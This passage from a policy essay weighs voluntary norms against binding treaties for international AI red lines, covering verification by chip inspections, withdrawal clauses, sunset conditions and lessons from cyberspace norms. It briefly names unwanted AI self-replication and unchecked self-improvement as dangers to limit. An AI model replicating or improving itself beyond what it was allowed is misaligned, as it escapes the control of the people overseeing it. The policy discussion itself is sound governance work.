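The case for starting with voluntary norms is mainly practical. The draft concedes that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to it. It proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full treaty in stages. It also expects several separate agreements to cover its parts and leaves many details to annexes, so its method resembles the GCSC's more than its demands do.

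The methods for checking compliance aren't ready either. Scher and Thiergart believe that governments could verify many agreements if they wanted to badly enough, but that the vast majority of the methods need years of research first. If states signed a treaty before then, they would have to take each other's word for much of their compliance.

Making a limit legally binding may add less than it appears to. Finke assumes that no signatory could switch off another's chips, and concludes that the great powers would comply with a treaty mainly to protect their reputations. States keep to voluntary norms for the same reason. He recommends letting a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, because governments may not sign a treaty they can't leave. The treaty would then bind a worried government for four months, which is about how long it takes to build a large data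 centre quickly.

Finke also asks when a limit should end, which red-line campaigns mostly don't address. He looked at treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate, and found that none sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse once it has achieved its purpose. An AI limit would probably need such conditions, since it also holds back useful technology. But a condition that tracks the real danger is hard to verify, and one that everyone can verify, such as a date, may have little to do with the danger. He suggests a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions. The GCSC faced the same problem of precision and consensus when drafting its norms.

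The cyber record should worry those who want to start with voluntary norms. States have had 11 such norms for cyberspace since 2015, but these have not become binding, and no inspectors check compliance. Western governments have argued against negotiating a treaty by pointing to the need to carry out the existing norms. Governments could use a voluntary AI norm the same way, and AI is changing too quickly to wait another decade for binding rules.

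The right order probably differs from one red line to another. A voluntary norm is a reasonable start for unwanted replication, because developers already have reasons to comply and governments could ask for tests and incident reports straight away. A promise to limit training or self-improvement is worth very little without inspection, because the gain from cheating is large and cheating is hard to see. Whatever its legal status, such a promise most needs verification, because a government can't lose its reputation over a breach that nobody detects.

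Some verification needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could visit data centres and count AI chips now, if governments let them in. Two governments could agree to such visits without a treaty, and anyone who wants a treaty will need the inspectors' experience.
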